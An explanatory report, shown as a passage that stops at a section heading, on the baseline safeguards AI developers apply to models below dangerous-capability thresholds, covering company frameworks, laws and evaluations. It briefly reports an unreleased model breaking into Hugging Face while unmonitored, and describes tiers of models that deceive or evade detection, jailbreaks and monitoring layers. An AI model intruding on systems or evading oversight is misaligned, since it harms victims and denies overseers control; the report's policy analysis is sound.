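# Baseline safety measures for frontier AI models below dangerous-capability thresholds

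## What a capability threshold is, and what lies below it

Baseline safety measures are the precautions that an AI developer applies to every model it releases, including models it considers too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe. They include published descriptions of the model, training to decline harmful requests, attempts by outsiders to break it, rules for customers, monitoring of use and ordinary information security. This report covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023 the leading developers have reserved their strictest precautions for models that reach a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer sets in advance. A below-threshold model is one that its developer judges, perhaps wrongly, to fall short of every such level, and it gets only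 the baseline measures.

### The if-then logic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined a capability threshold as a level of ability at which a model posed meaningfully more risk under the existing safeguards, so the company had to strengthen them. One threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. This help was measured against what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. The field calls the added ability uplift. If a model provided that much uplift, Anthropic had to apply the ASL-3 Standard, a stricter set of protections against misuse and against theft of the model by attackers other than states.

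OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A model has High capability if it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model has Critical capability if it introduces a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and safeguards must then be in place while the model is still under development. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

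The commitment is conditional to avoid needless expense. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the dangerous ability as a tripwire. A developer takes on difficult and expensive protections once a model trips it, and doesn't apply them to models that pose no such risk. Below the threshold, the model's own lack of ability is the public's main protection against catastrophe. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence in their safety, and that even its most advanced models could not pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity with the safeguards off. On that reasoning, baseline safeguards need not withstand a determined attacker, because an attacker who gets past them would find little that could help cause a catastrophe.

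This reasoning holds only if the developer has measured the model correctly. To guard against error, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model fell far enough short. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model, and that its chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

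### Where the idea came from

Anthropic modelled its "AI safety levels" loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to use stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. It credited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, with first suggesting the scheme, and later credited METR, the testing organisation that grew out of it.

Anthropic (2023) published the first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and limited it to catastrophic risks, in which a model directly causes large-scale devastation. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind also adopted a broadly similar framework within months, according to Anthropic (2026). At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks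 with thresholds.

Anthropic has since restructured its policy, in February 2026, partly because it had found fixed capability levels far more ambiguous in practice than it expected. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework as well. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (5 November 2026) reports that OpenAI was still using the old High and Critical ratings for its security models.

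### How high the bar is

OpenAI chooses its thresholds by asking which capabilities could lead to severe harm, which a footnote in its 2025 framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the same footnote, the company says it deliberately set the bar high so that the worst risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same dollar figure but referred less precisely to the severe harm or death of "many individuals".

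OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet newer laws in California and the European Union, uses a legal definition that covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property losses in a single incident. A cyberattack that killed 200 people and cost $5 billion would far exceed those figures but still fall far short of what the Preparedness Framework calls severe harm.

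Size is not the only filter. OpenAI tracks a risk, and so gives it thresholds, only if the risk meets five criteria:

- plausible: there is an identifiable path from the model's ability to the severe harm
- measurable: tests exist, or could exist, that follow the ability closely
- severe: the harm reaches the level just described
- net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021
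- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to stop it once it is under way

Fraud, for example, would probably fail the last criterion however large the losses grew. Losses to scams could in principle reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but they would build up over years through thefts that banks and police can partly trace and undo.

Whether persuasion should have a capability threshold is contested. OpenAI's trial framework had thresholds for it, but the 2025 version dropped them. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI argued that the problem mostly needs answers from society at large and does not fit its criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this unconvincing, arguing that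 a response from society may well be necessary but does not relieve the developer of responsibility. He has a point about the reasoning, since needing outside help is no reason to stop measuring. Anthropic also left persuasion out, but made the more modest argument that nobody yet understood the capability well enough. Newer laws have led OpenAI to address manipulation in its documents again, though without measured levels. In its governance framework, the company calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand.

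What lies below the thresholds depends partly on which thresholds a developer sets. Anthropic's May 2025 policy listed sophisticated cyberattacks for continued study but set no threshold for them, so a Claude model could in principle have become very good at such attacks without automatically triggering stronger safeguards.

Even in the areas that developers track, a model below the threshold may have some dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's governance framework sorts models into risk tiers. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the second tier closely matches the High threshold, so the lowest tier shows what a model below that threshold may still be able to do.

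| Area | Lowest tier | Second tier |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Help no better than public resources, or material technical help to live operations that use known methods | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor uplift to experts; may include step-by-step procedures | Meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in creating a known threat |
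| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks of many steps; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations | Works about as well as a human expert on long tasks; can reliably evade detection |

OpenAI's examples for the lowest cyber tier include coordinated campaigns against several organisations and advice that helps attackers stay hidden for longer. Such a campaign could still seriously harm its victims.

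### The broad risks

Most of the harm that people can do with a chatbot or an image generator falls outside the tracked areas. A scammer can have a model write a thousand letters, each tailored to its recipient. Someone with a grudge can use one to harass a former partner, or to make sexual images of a real person without their consent. A model can encourage self-harm in a user who came to it in distress. An employer may use a model to rank job applicants without noticing that it is biased against some groups. Petty criminals can get help with ordinary malware, such as password stealers that use well-known methods, and a government or a political consultant can run an influence operation through fake personas.

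None of this requires a capability above a threshold. The thresholds describe things that very few people can do now, and the worry is that a model would enable more people to do them. Many people can already defraud strangers, but a model makes fraud faster and very cheap, and lets swindlers communicate fluently in languages they do not speak. Testing whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on a pathogen does not measure any of these effects.

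Some of the harms involve no wrongdoer either. The employer with the biased ranking wanted a fair one, and the user in distress wanted company. In such cases the danger comes from using an ordinary ability in a sensitive setting, so the same model may be harmless when it summarises minutes and harmful when it screens tenants. A developer can truthfully announce that its model has crossed no threshold without telling the public anything about these uses. Models above the thresholds can cause all of these harms too, so baseline safeguards apply to every model.

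### Preventing harm and revealing it

Some baseline measures prevent harm, while others only detect it, before or after release, and someone then has to act. Developers usually list the two kinds together, and Anthropic's ASL-2 Standard, its baseline for deployment and security, contained both.

In refusal training, the clearest example of prevention, the developer uses examples and feedback to train the model to decline requests for help in causing harm. In Anthropic's variant, Constitutional AI, the model learns by criticising and revising its own answers according to written principles. Users can sometimes defeat this training with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help it learned to refuse.

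A classifier is a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs for harmful material. It prevents harm if it blocks the exchange, but it can only reveal harm if it just flags the exchange for a person to review later.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Other safeguards depend on protecting the weights from theft, because anyone who holds them may be able to undo the refusal training, as the Carnegie Endowment paper points out. Some developers choose to give up this protection by publishing their weights for anyone to download.

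A usage policy is the developer's set of rules on what customers may do. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) lists deceptive political campaigns, election interference, weapons development and unauthorised surveillance among the uses Anthropic forbids in the version of its policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. Such rules deter people who care about losing their account, but do nothing about others until the developer catches them.

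Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail, and it is external when people outside the developer do it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company also runs a bug bounty, which pays anyone who finds the kind of jailbreak it is worried about. Both methods find weaknesses, but users are no safer unless the developer fixes them.

A model card is the developer's published account of a model's abilities, limits, tests and intended uses. It does not directly prevent harm, but a hospital can decide not to buy a model after reading in its card that the model handles drug doses badly.

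Monitoring of use is harder to classify. OpenAI describes its purpose as stopping or catching malicious users before they have done an unacceptable amount of harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection, so that when one fails the others may prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. How well this works depends on how fast the alarm comes and how much damage can be done before it does. Constantin reports that, for its most capable training runs, OpenAI now aims for an alert within 30 minutes, which takes about 20 per cent more computing. That is quick for a spam campaign but could be too slow for an automated break-in.

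OpenAI leaves some harms out of its thresholds because society can remedy them. For the same reason, discovering these harms late still helps. A developer that closes a network of fake accounts after a week prevents the harm the network would have done in the following weeks. But the criterion concerns society as a whole. The harm is as irremediable as any for a woman whose face is on a forged sexual image, or for the family of a user who has killed himself, and a measure that only detects harm comes too late for them.

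## What company policies and laws require below the thresholds

Published policies show what developers have promised to do for models below the thresholds, and laws show what they must do. Neither proves that developers follow through or that the measures work, but customers and regulators can hold a company only to written promises and legal requirements.

### Anthropic's ASL-2 Deployment Standard

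The fullest written baseline is the ASL-2 Standard, a single page in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). When that version took effect in May 2025, every Anthropic model had to meet at least this standard. One half covered protecting the company's systems from opportunistic thieves. The other, the Deployment Standard, had four items on how people use the models.

The standard's item on usage policies and model cards required Anthropic to publish a model card for each "significant" new model. The standard did not define "significant", so the company could decide that a small update needed no card. Anthropic also had to enforce a usage policy that restricted, at a minimum, catastrophic and high-harm uses, such as producing content that could threaten the existence of humankind or do direct and severe harm to individuals. A spam campaign or a biased tenant-screening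 tool might fall outside that minimum. Anthropic's actual usage policy also banned fraud and misinformation, but the company could have dropped those bans without breaching the standard.

The standard also required Anthropic to train its models to refuse requests for help in causing harm, using Constitutional AI or a better technique, and to use AI models to help detect and act on misuse. It set no deadline for acting on a detection and no minimum refusal rate, so a model that refused only half of all harmful requests would arguably have satisfied the wording.

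The rules on fine-tuning were more specific. In fine-tuning, a customer trains a model further on the customer's own examples, which can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic had to filter the customer's data for harmful material and then run automated tests to check that the model still refused such requests. Anthropic could switch off these protections in a very few individually negotiated cases, for extremely low-risk uses that involved company personnel.

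Anthropic also had to give users a clear way to report dangerous outputs from within the product, and to run a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. Someone who found a trick that produced a single harassing letter could report it, but the standard did not entitle them to a reward. The company again promised no response time.

Anthropic described the purpose of the ASL-2 measures as reducing the prevalence of misuse, which is a modest aim. Under the stricter ASL-3 Standard, it had to assess whether its safeguards withstood persistent attempts at misuse. The ASL-2 Standard included no such test, so Anthropic could meet it by having the measures in place, regardless of how well they worked.

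There is also little public evidence on whether Anthropic kept these promises. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted to a few shortfalls, all in its tests of dangerous capabilities, such as finishing one round of evaluations three days late. Version 2.2 called for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its main procedures.

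### What replaced it

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the ASL-2 Standard as a separate requirement. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the term "ASL-2" appears only in the list of past changes. Anthropic still uses AI safety levels to describe the safeguards on its existing models. It found a fixed list of controls too rigid for future models, and now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

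The current policy has a table of four thresholds. The lowest threshold covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, and a model that reaches it gets protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The other three cover new chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Cyberattacks still have no threshold of their own. The table lists no safeguards for models below the lowest threshold.

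Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite mostly concerned more capable models, and it seems to have dropped the baseline list because it was trying to solve problems with those models. It said it could no longer show convincingly that biological risks were low, because its models passed most of the quick tests, while slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results. It also complained that governments had moved slowly, and warned that one company might be unable to meet the highest security levels alone. It said it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and had found ASL-3 feasible.

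Anthropic now covers less capable models in its Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. Each report must cover every model that the company has publicly deployed. For each model or group of similar models, Anthropic must give evidence about capabilities and behaviour, list the safeguards in place and discuss how effective they are.

If Anthropic had stopped filtering customers' fine-tuning data under version 2.2 of its policy, it would have breached the standard unless one of the narrow exceptions applied. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must either keep to the practices it has described or report noteworthy departures from them, usually in the next Risk Report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. This is a weaker promise to prevent harm, but the new policy is stronger on disclosure in one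 respect, because the old standard never obliged Anthropic to discuss whether its baseline safeguards worked.

Anthropic's Risk Reports deal with catastrophic risks, by which the company means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. For other harms, it refers readers to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. A Risk Report therefore need not cover fraud, harassment or self-harm.

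Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For other models, the analysis can wait until the next regular report, which may be months away. A system card may cover the model in the meantime. Anthropic mentions that it publishes system cards with new releases, but the policy no longer requires it to.

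Anthropic's policy does not require external review for weaker models either. Review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, may request a review in other cases. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

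Anthropic's current policy no longer lists measures that the company must take for every model. This doesn't mean that Anthropic has stopped training its models to refuse, and it still has a usage policy and a bug bounty.

### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding some models back. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of "new advanced" models. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* refers to new frontier models and adds that Anthropic had postponed full internal use of one.

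Under that wording, the pause does not cover less capable models. But neither outlet reports how Anthropic distinguishes advanced models from ordinary ones, or any promise to keep releasing weaker models. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, the company postponed the launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent potential misuse. That reason would be weaker for a model that could do less damage.

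When Amodei announced the pause in releases, he also announced a separate delay in training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks and could extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January. It will also try out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

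These measures are aimed at the strongest models, but the staffing changes that accompany them could also help weaker ones. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Nolan reports that it is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Better monitoring and refusal training could carry over to weaker models, though the staffing changes are not evidence that they have.

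### OpenAI and the missing levels

OpenAI's trial framework had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. A model was rated Medium if, for example, it gave experts meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped Low and Medium, saying they had no practical role in its work under the framework.

That explanation is largely fair. Under the trial version, OpenAI could release a model rated Medium without adding any safeguards, so the change mostly removed a public label rather than a protection. But the label was useful because outsiders could tell from a Medium rating that a model had moved some way towards a threshold, whereas "below High" covers everything from a barely useful model to one that has almost reached the threshold. The lowest risk tier in OpenAI's separate governance framework has since restored some of that detail.

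In a 2025 paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri, Daniell and colleagues examined which actions the April 2025 framework demands, encourages, allows or forbids. They also compared the risks it covers with a large public catalogue of AI risks, and found that it calls for OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of them. They concluded that the framework encourages the company to release systems with "Medium" capabilities and lets the chief executive release even more dangerous ones.

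The point about weaker models is hard to dispute as a reading of the text, because the framework guarantees no safeguards for a model below the High threshold. OpenAI answers that its wider safety work covers lesser harms. It does train its models to refuse harmful requests, and its usage policies apply to all of them. Coggins and colleagues studied what the framework guarantees, so their findings cannot show that OpenAI neglects this other work.

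OpenAI's framework sets no minimum for wider safety work, so OpenAI could cut that work back without breaching the framework. A user who wants to know what protects them from ordinary harms must look through other documents, which OpenAI can change separately.

### The other developers

Most of the other large developers also organised their frameworks around severe risks and left ordinary safeguards to other policies. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework used "critical capability levels" and earlier alert thresholds meant to warn the company that a model was approaching them. In its February 2025 framework, Amazon committed not to release a model that exceeded a critical threshold unless appropriate safeguards were in place.

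Meta's framework, also from February 2025, differed slightly in naming a risk level, "moderate", below the thresholds. Meta would stop developing a model it judged to be critical risk and would not release one it judged to be high risk. It could release a moderate-risk model, with safeguards that depended on the test results and on how it planned to release the model.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took another approach in August 2025. It set numerical limits on how its models behaved. A model was to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK, which measures whether a model will contradict what it otherwise appears to believe. A limit of this kind can apply to a weak model as easily as to a strong one, and outsiders can check it if they have the questions. But half is a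 very lenient limit for dishonesty, and the weapons questions show nothing about fraud or harassment.

| Company and version | Levels or limits | What the framework provides below them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four thresholds: known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned systems, automated research | Risk Reports on all publicly deployed models; no list of required safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical | No guaranteed safeguards; wider safety work applies |
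| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capability levels, with earlier alert thresholds | Tests for early warning; ordinary safeguards come from other policies |
| Meta, February 2025 | Moderate, High and Critical | Release allowed at Moderate, with safeguards that depend on test results |
| xAI, August 2025 | Limits on measured behaviour, including answers about weapons | The same limits on behaviour can apply to weaker models |
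| Amazon, February 2025 | Critical capability thresholds | Ordinary safeguards come from other policies |

Of these texts, only the old ASL-2 Standard set out a range of everyday safeguards and made them compulsory for every model, although it had no numbers, unlike xAI's framework.

### What the law adds

Legislators have mostly based developers' duties on training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and sometimes also on revenue, rather than on developers' own capability tests. A developer knows both figures without judging how dangerous its model is. If a model exceeds the compute limit, the duties apply even if the developer's tests show that it could not help anyone build a weapon.

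| Law | Trigger | Start date | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Basic duties for all such models; more above 10²⁵ operations | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
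| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Closely follows California's triggers | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

California's law comes closest to making model cards compulsory. A developer that releases a new model above the compute limit must publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use and a way to contact the developer. Developers above the revenue limit must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

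That last duty makes formerly voluntary promises legally binding, but only those in the published framework, which the law requires to address only catastrophic risk. A California regulator could therefore act if a large developer ignored its own rules on biological weapons, but would have no similar power under this law if the developer let its protections against romance scams lapse. Anthropic meets the law's framework requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

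The EU's AI Act also covers models below California's compute threshold. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

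A provider of a model with systemic risk must test the model, including by trying to make it fail, and reduce the risks the provider finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can use the model's measured ability to argue to the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, but these duties apply until the Commission agrees.

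The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that signatories must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The last of these includes persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its own thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act. Providers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

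Compute is a crude measure of capability because training efficiency varies, so a capable model may stay under the limit while a mediocre one crosses it. A large company's smaller models may also fall below California's limit and so need no transparency report, even if millions of people use them. The main constraints on these models are the company's own policies and general laws, such as those on fraud and consumer protection.

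The proposals now under discussion would do little to change that. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a law with five elements, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Scripps News reports that Amodei wants the risk assessments to cover models used inside the leading companies as well as those on sale. Independent testing could also catch a model that its developer wrongly judged safe. But his plan focuses on the most powerful systems and would leave developers largely free to decide how well their ordinary models must resist ordinary misuse.

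## How a developer decides that a model is below the threshold

A model gets only the baseline safeguards because its developer has found that it is below every capability threshold. If that finding is wrong, people may be relying on ordinary refusal training and a usage policy to contain a model that could help someone build a weapon. The developer itself chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what the scores mean.

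Anthropic set out its procedure step by step in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from May 2025 until the company rewrote the policy in February 2026.

### Deciding whether to test

Anthropic first did a preliminary assessment to determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested fully. A model met this standard if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, judged by automated tests in risky subjects, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and tools had accumulated, since these can make even an existing model more capable. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

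Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the extra training computation that would have produced it. Models' scores improve along a fairly regular curve as training computation increases, so a developer can estimate how much more computation the old model would have needed to match the new one. If a company doubles the computation in its next training run and also finds a method that gets twice as much out of each operation, the new model should perform like the old one trained with four times the computation. Effective compute would then have risen fourfold, while the number of raw operations, the only measure used in laws like those in California and the EU, would have doubled.

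In a footnote on a different threshold, Anthropic estimated that the effective scale of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. At that rate, a fourfold rise would take about 4.7 months (12 × ln 4 / ln 35), so the fourfold trigger would come before the six-month one.

However, the 35-fold figure is the product of three estimates: 4.2-fold growth from more computation, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after the main training run. Anthropic defined effective compute for models that have just finished the main run, and it used elapsed time to account for later improvements because it had no good way of measuring them. Without the third factor, growth is about 11.8-fold a year and a fourfold rise takes about 6.7 months. This calculation fits the definition better, and under it the six-month trigger comes first by about three weeks.

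On either calculation, a company that kept pace with the trend would have had to run full tests at least twice a year. Anthropic's original policy required them every three months. The company relaxed this in October 2024, saying that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. But under the new policy a finding of "below" could be almost six months old, while users kept discovering better ways to work with the model.

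Comparing each model with the last fully tested one was a sensible precaution, because small upgrades would add up toward the next full test. Anthropic planned to track effective compute using a weighted mixture of tests in fields such as coding and science. But this measure could miss a sharp improvement in virology, which might barely change the average. The company acknowledged that the concept of effective compute was fairly new and that measuring it was an open research question.

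### Making the case

If a model needed the full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic defined these enhancements as techniques that a group with moderate resources could use without special infrastructure or secret information. The company therefore had to consider what outsiders might get from the model in the following months, including by stealing it or altering it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service.

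To show that a model was below the threshold, Anthropic first had to map the threats by identifying who might misuse the model, by what route, and which missing abilities were holding them back. It had to argue convincingly that it had not left out any route that carried substantial risk. It then had to provide strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that low scores reflected the model's abilities rather than a fault in the test.

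Anthropic also had to make a serious effort at elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. Because an attacker might jailbreak or steal the model, testers had to use versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as further fine-tuning, expert prompting or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task). Finally, staff had to forecast whether scores were likely to rise before the next round of tests, though Anthropic asked only for informal estimates.

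Anthropic had a shortcut for the two thresholds on automating AI research. A model counted as below them if it was shown to be unable to independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. A model that failed at those tasks could hardly replace a researcher.

Anthropic aimed to finish all this within about a month. Staff wrote up the evidence in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it was good enough. The company also asked for internal and external comments, but it used them mainly to improve later methods, except on high-stakes questions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the decision before the release, but the policy did not require their approval.

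The procedure's best protection against wishful thinking was its rule that a model not shown to be below the threshold counted as having crossed it, so weak evidence led to stronger safeguards. But the policy did not quantify "sufficiently" far below. Anthropic's first version had called for a sixfold safety buffer, which the company later dropped because the science of testing was too immature to show how large a buffer should be. That reason was fair, but it meant two executives had to judge the margin themselves.

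### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has neither the fourfold nor the six-month trigger. It now requires a separate analysis of a released model if the model is "significantly more capable", but does not quantify that phrase. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic must publish such an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

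Anthropic still uses the idea behind effective compute to define its threshold for automated research, which is a doubling of the rate of progress. If effective compute normally increases ninefold in a year, a year at double speed would bring two years' worth of progress, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Anthropic's policy also no longer includes the old four-part case. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, but the policy no longer specifies how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities. It also omits the rule that a model counts as having crossed a threshold when there is doubt about whether it has, though Anthropic has continued to apply stronger safeguards in such cases.

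Anthropic now often decides whether a model is below a threshold by comparing it with stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as not exceeding the abilities of the company's larger models. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) applied the same reasoning to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 167.93 on the company's combined capability index, compared with 169.12 for Claude Opus 5.5. Since Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher thresholds for weapons and research, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 had not either.

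This saves a lot of testing, and it works if the stronger model is better at everything that matters, but sometimes it isn't. On the part of one biology test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, the small Claude Haiku 5.5 did better than the larger Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A combined index would have hidden this discrepancy. Anthropic looked further and found that Haiku 5.5 struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences and also struggled with long research tasks.

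A comparison with a stronger model also cannot show that a model is below a threshold that the stronger model may have crossed. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having crossed CB-1, its lowest threshold, which covers known chemical or biological weapons. To show that a weaker model is below CB-1, Anthropic would need to test it directly or compare it with a model that is itself below CB-1.

### Claude Haiku 4.5

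Anthropic used both methods in October 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model. It ran what it called "rule-out" tests and compared the results with those of Claude Sonnet 4, which it had released under ASL-2 five months earlier. Showing that Haiku 4.5 was weaker than Anthropic's two most recent models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, would not have been enough, because both were under the ASL-3 Standard.

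Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model gives these results, among others:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: laboratory procedures | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SeqQA: DNA and protein sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloning Scenarios: planning work with DNA | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| FigQA: reading scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| VCT: solving problems in virology | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
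| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hard software tasks, average score | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Cybench: hacking challenges solved | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

In Anthropic's software evaluation, Haiku 4.5 scored well below the 50 per cent that would have suggested it had reached the two-to-eight-hour level. Cybench had no pass mark because the policy set no threshold for cyberattacks.

The biology results need more interpretation. Anthropic counted Haiku 4.5 as clearly below Sonnet 4 on three of its five biology evaluations, treating the first four rows of the table as one evaluation. But most of the gaps in those four rows and in VCT are only a few hundredths, and the card gives no margins of error for them. Haiku 4.5 did much better than Sonnet 4 on the first long virology task, mainly because it was better at designing sequences. But it did very badly at this in the second task, so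 Anthropic concluded that the skill was not reliable.

The fifth biology evaluation measured whether a model could help someone get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Sonnet 4 already had full or nearly full marks on four of the five criteria, which left little room to detect whether Haiku 4.5 was more dangerous. On the remaining criterion, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.5, slightly above earlier models.

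Together, the scores are reasonable evidence that Haiku 4.5 was about as capable in biology as Sonnet 4. They do not independently show how far either model was from the threshold, so any mistake in the assessment of Sonnet 4 would also affect the assessment of Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had assessed Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 and judged that Sonnet 4's improvements were noteworthy but did not approach the threshold.

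Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Haiku 4.5, with no expert red-teaming and no trials to measure whether people did better with the model's help. It also skipped the testing by government partners that its larger models went through before release, because it did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model. In its favour, the company tested several versions, including some trained to help without refusing, and reported results for the version that scored highest in most of the tests.

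Anthropic's public announcement, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, attributed the ASL-2 release to "only limited risks" involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That claim is broader than the evidence in the model's system card, where all the threshold tests on weapons concern biology.

### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI came to a similar conclusion in April 2025 about o3 and o4-mini, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and determined that neither model had reached High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI could therefore release them without the added safeguards that its framework requires for models at High.

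In the system card for the two models, the company warned that several biology tests indicated its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It expected them to cross that threshold soon, which the label "below High" does not convey on its own.

### When developers could not rule it out

Within three months of that release, both companies had applied stronger safeguards to models that they had not shown to be dangerous.

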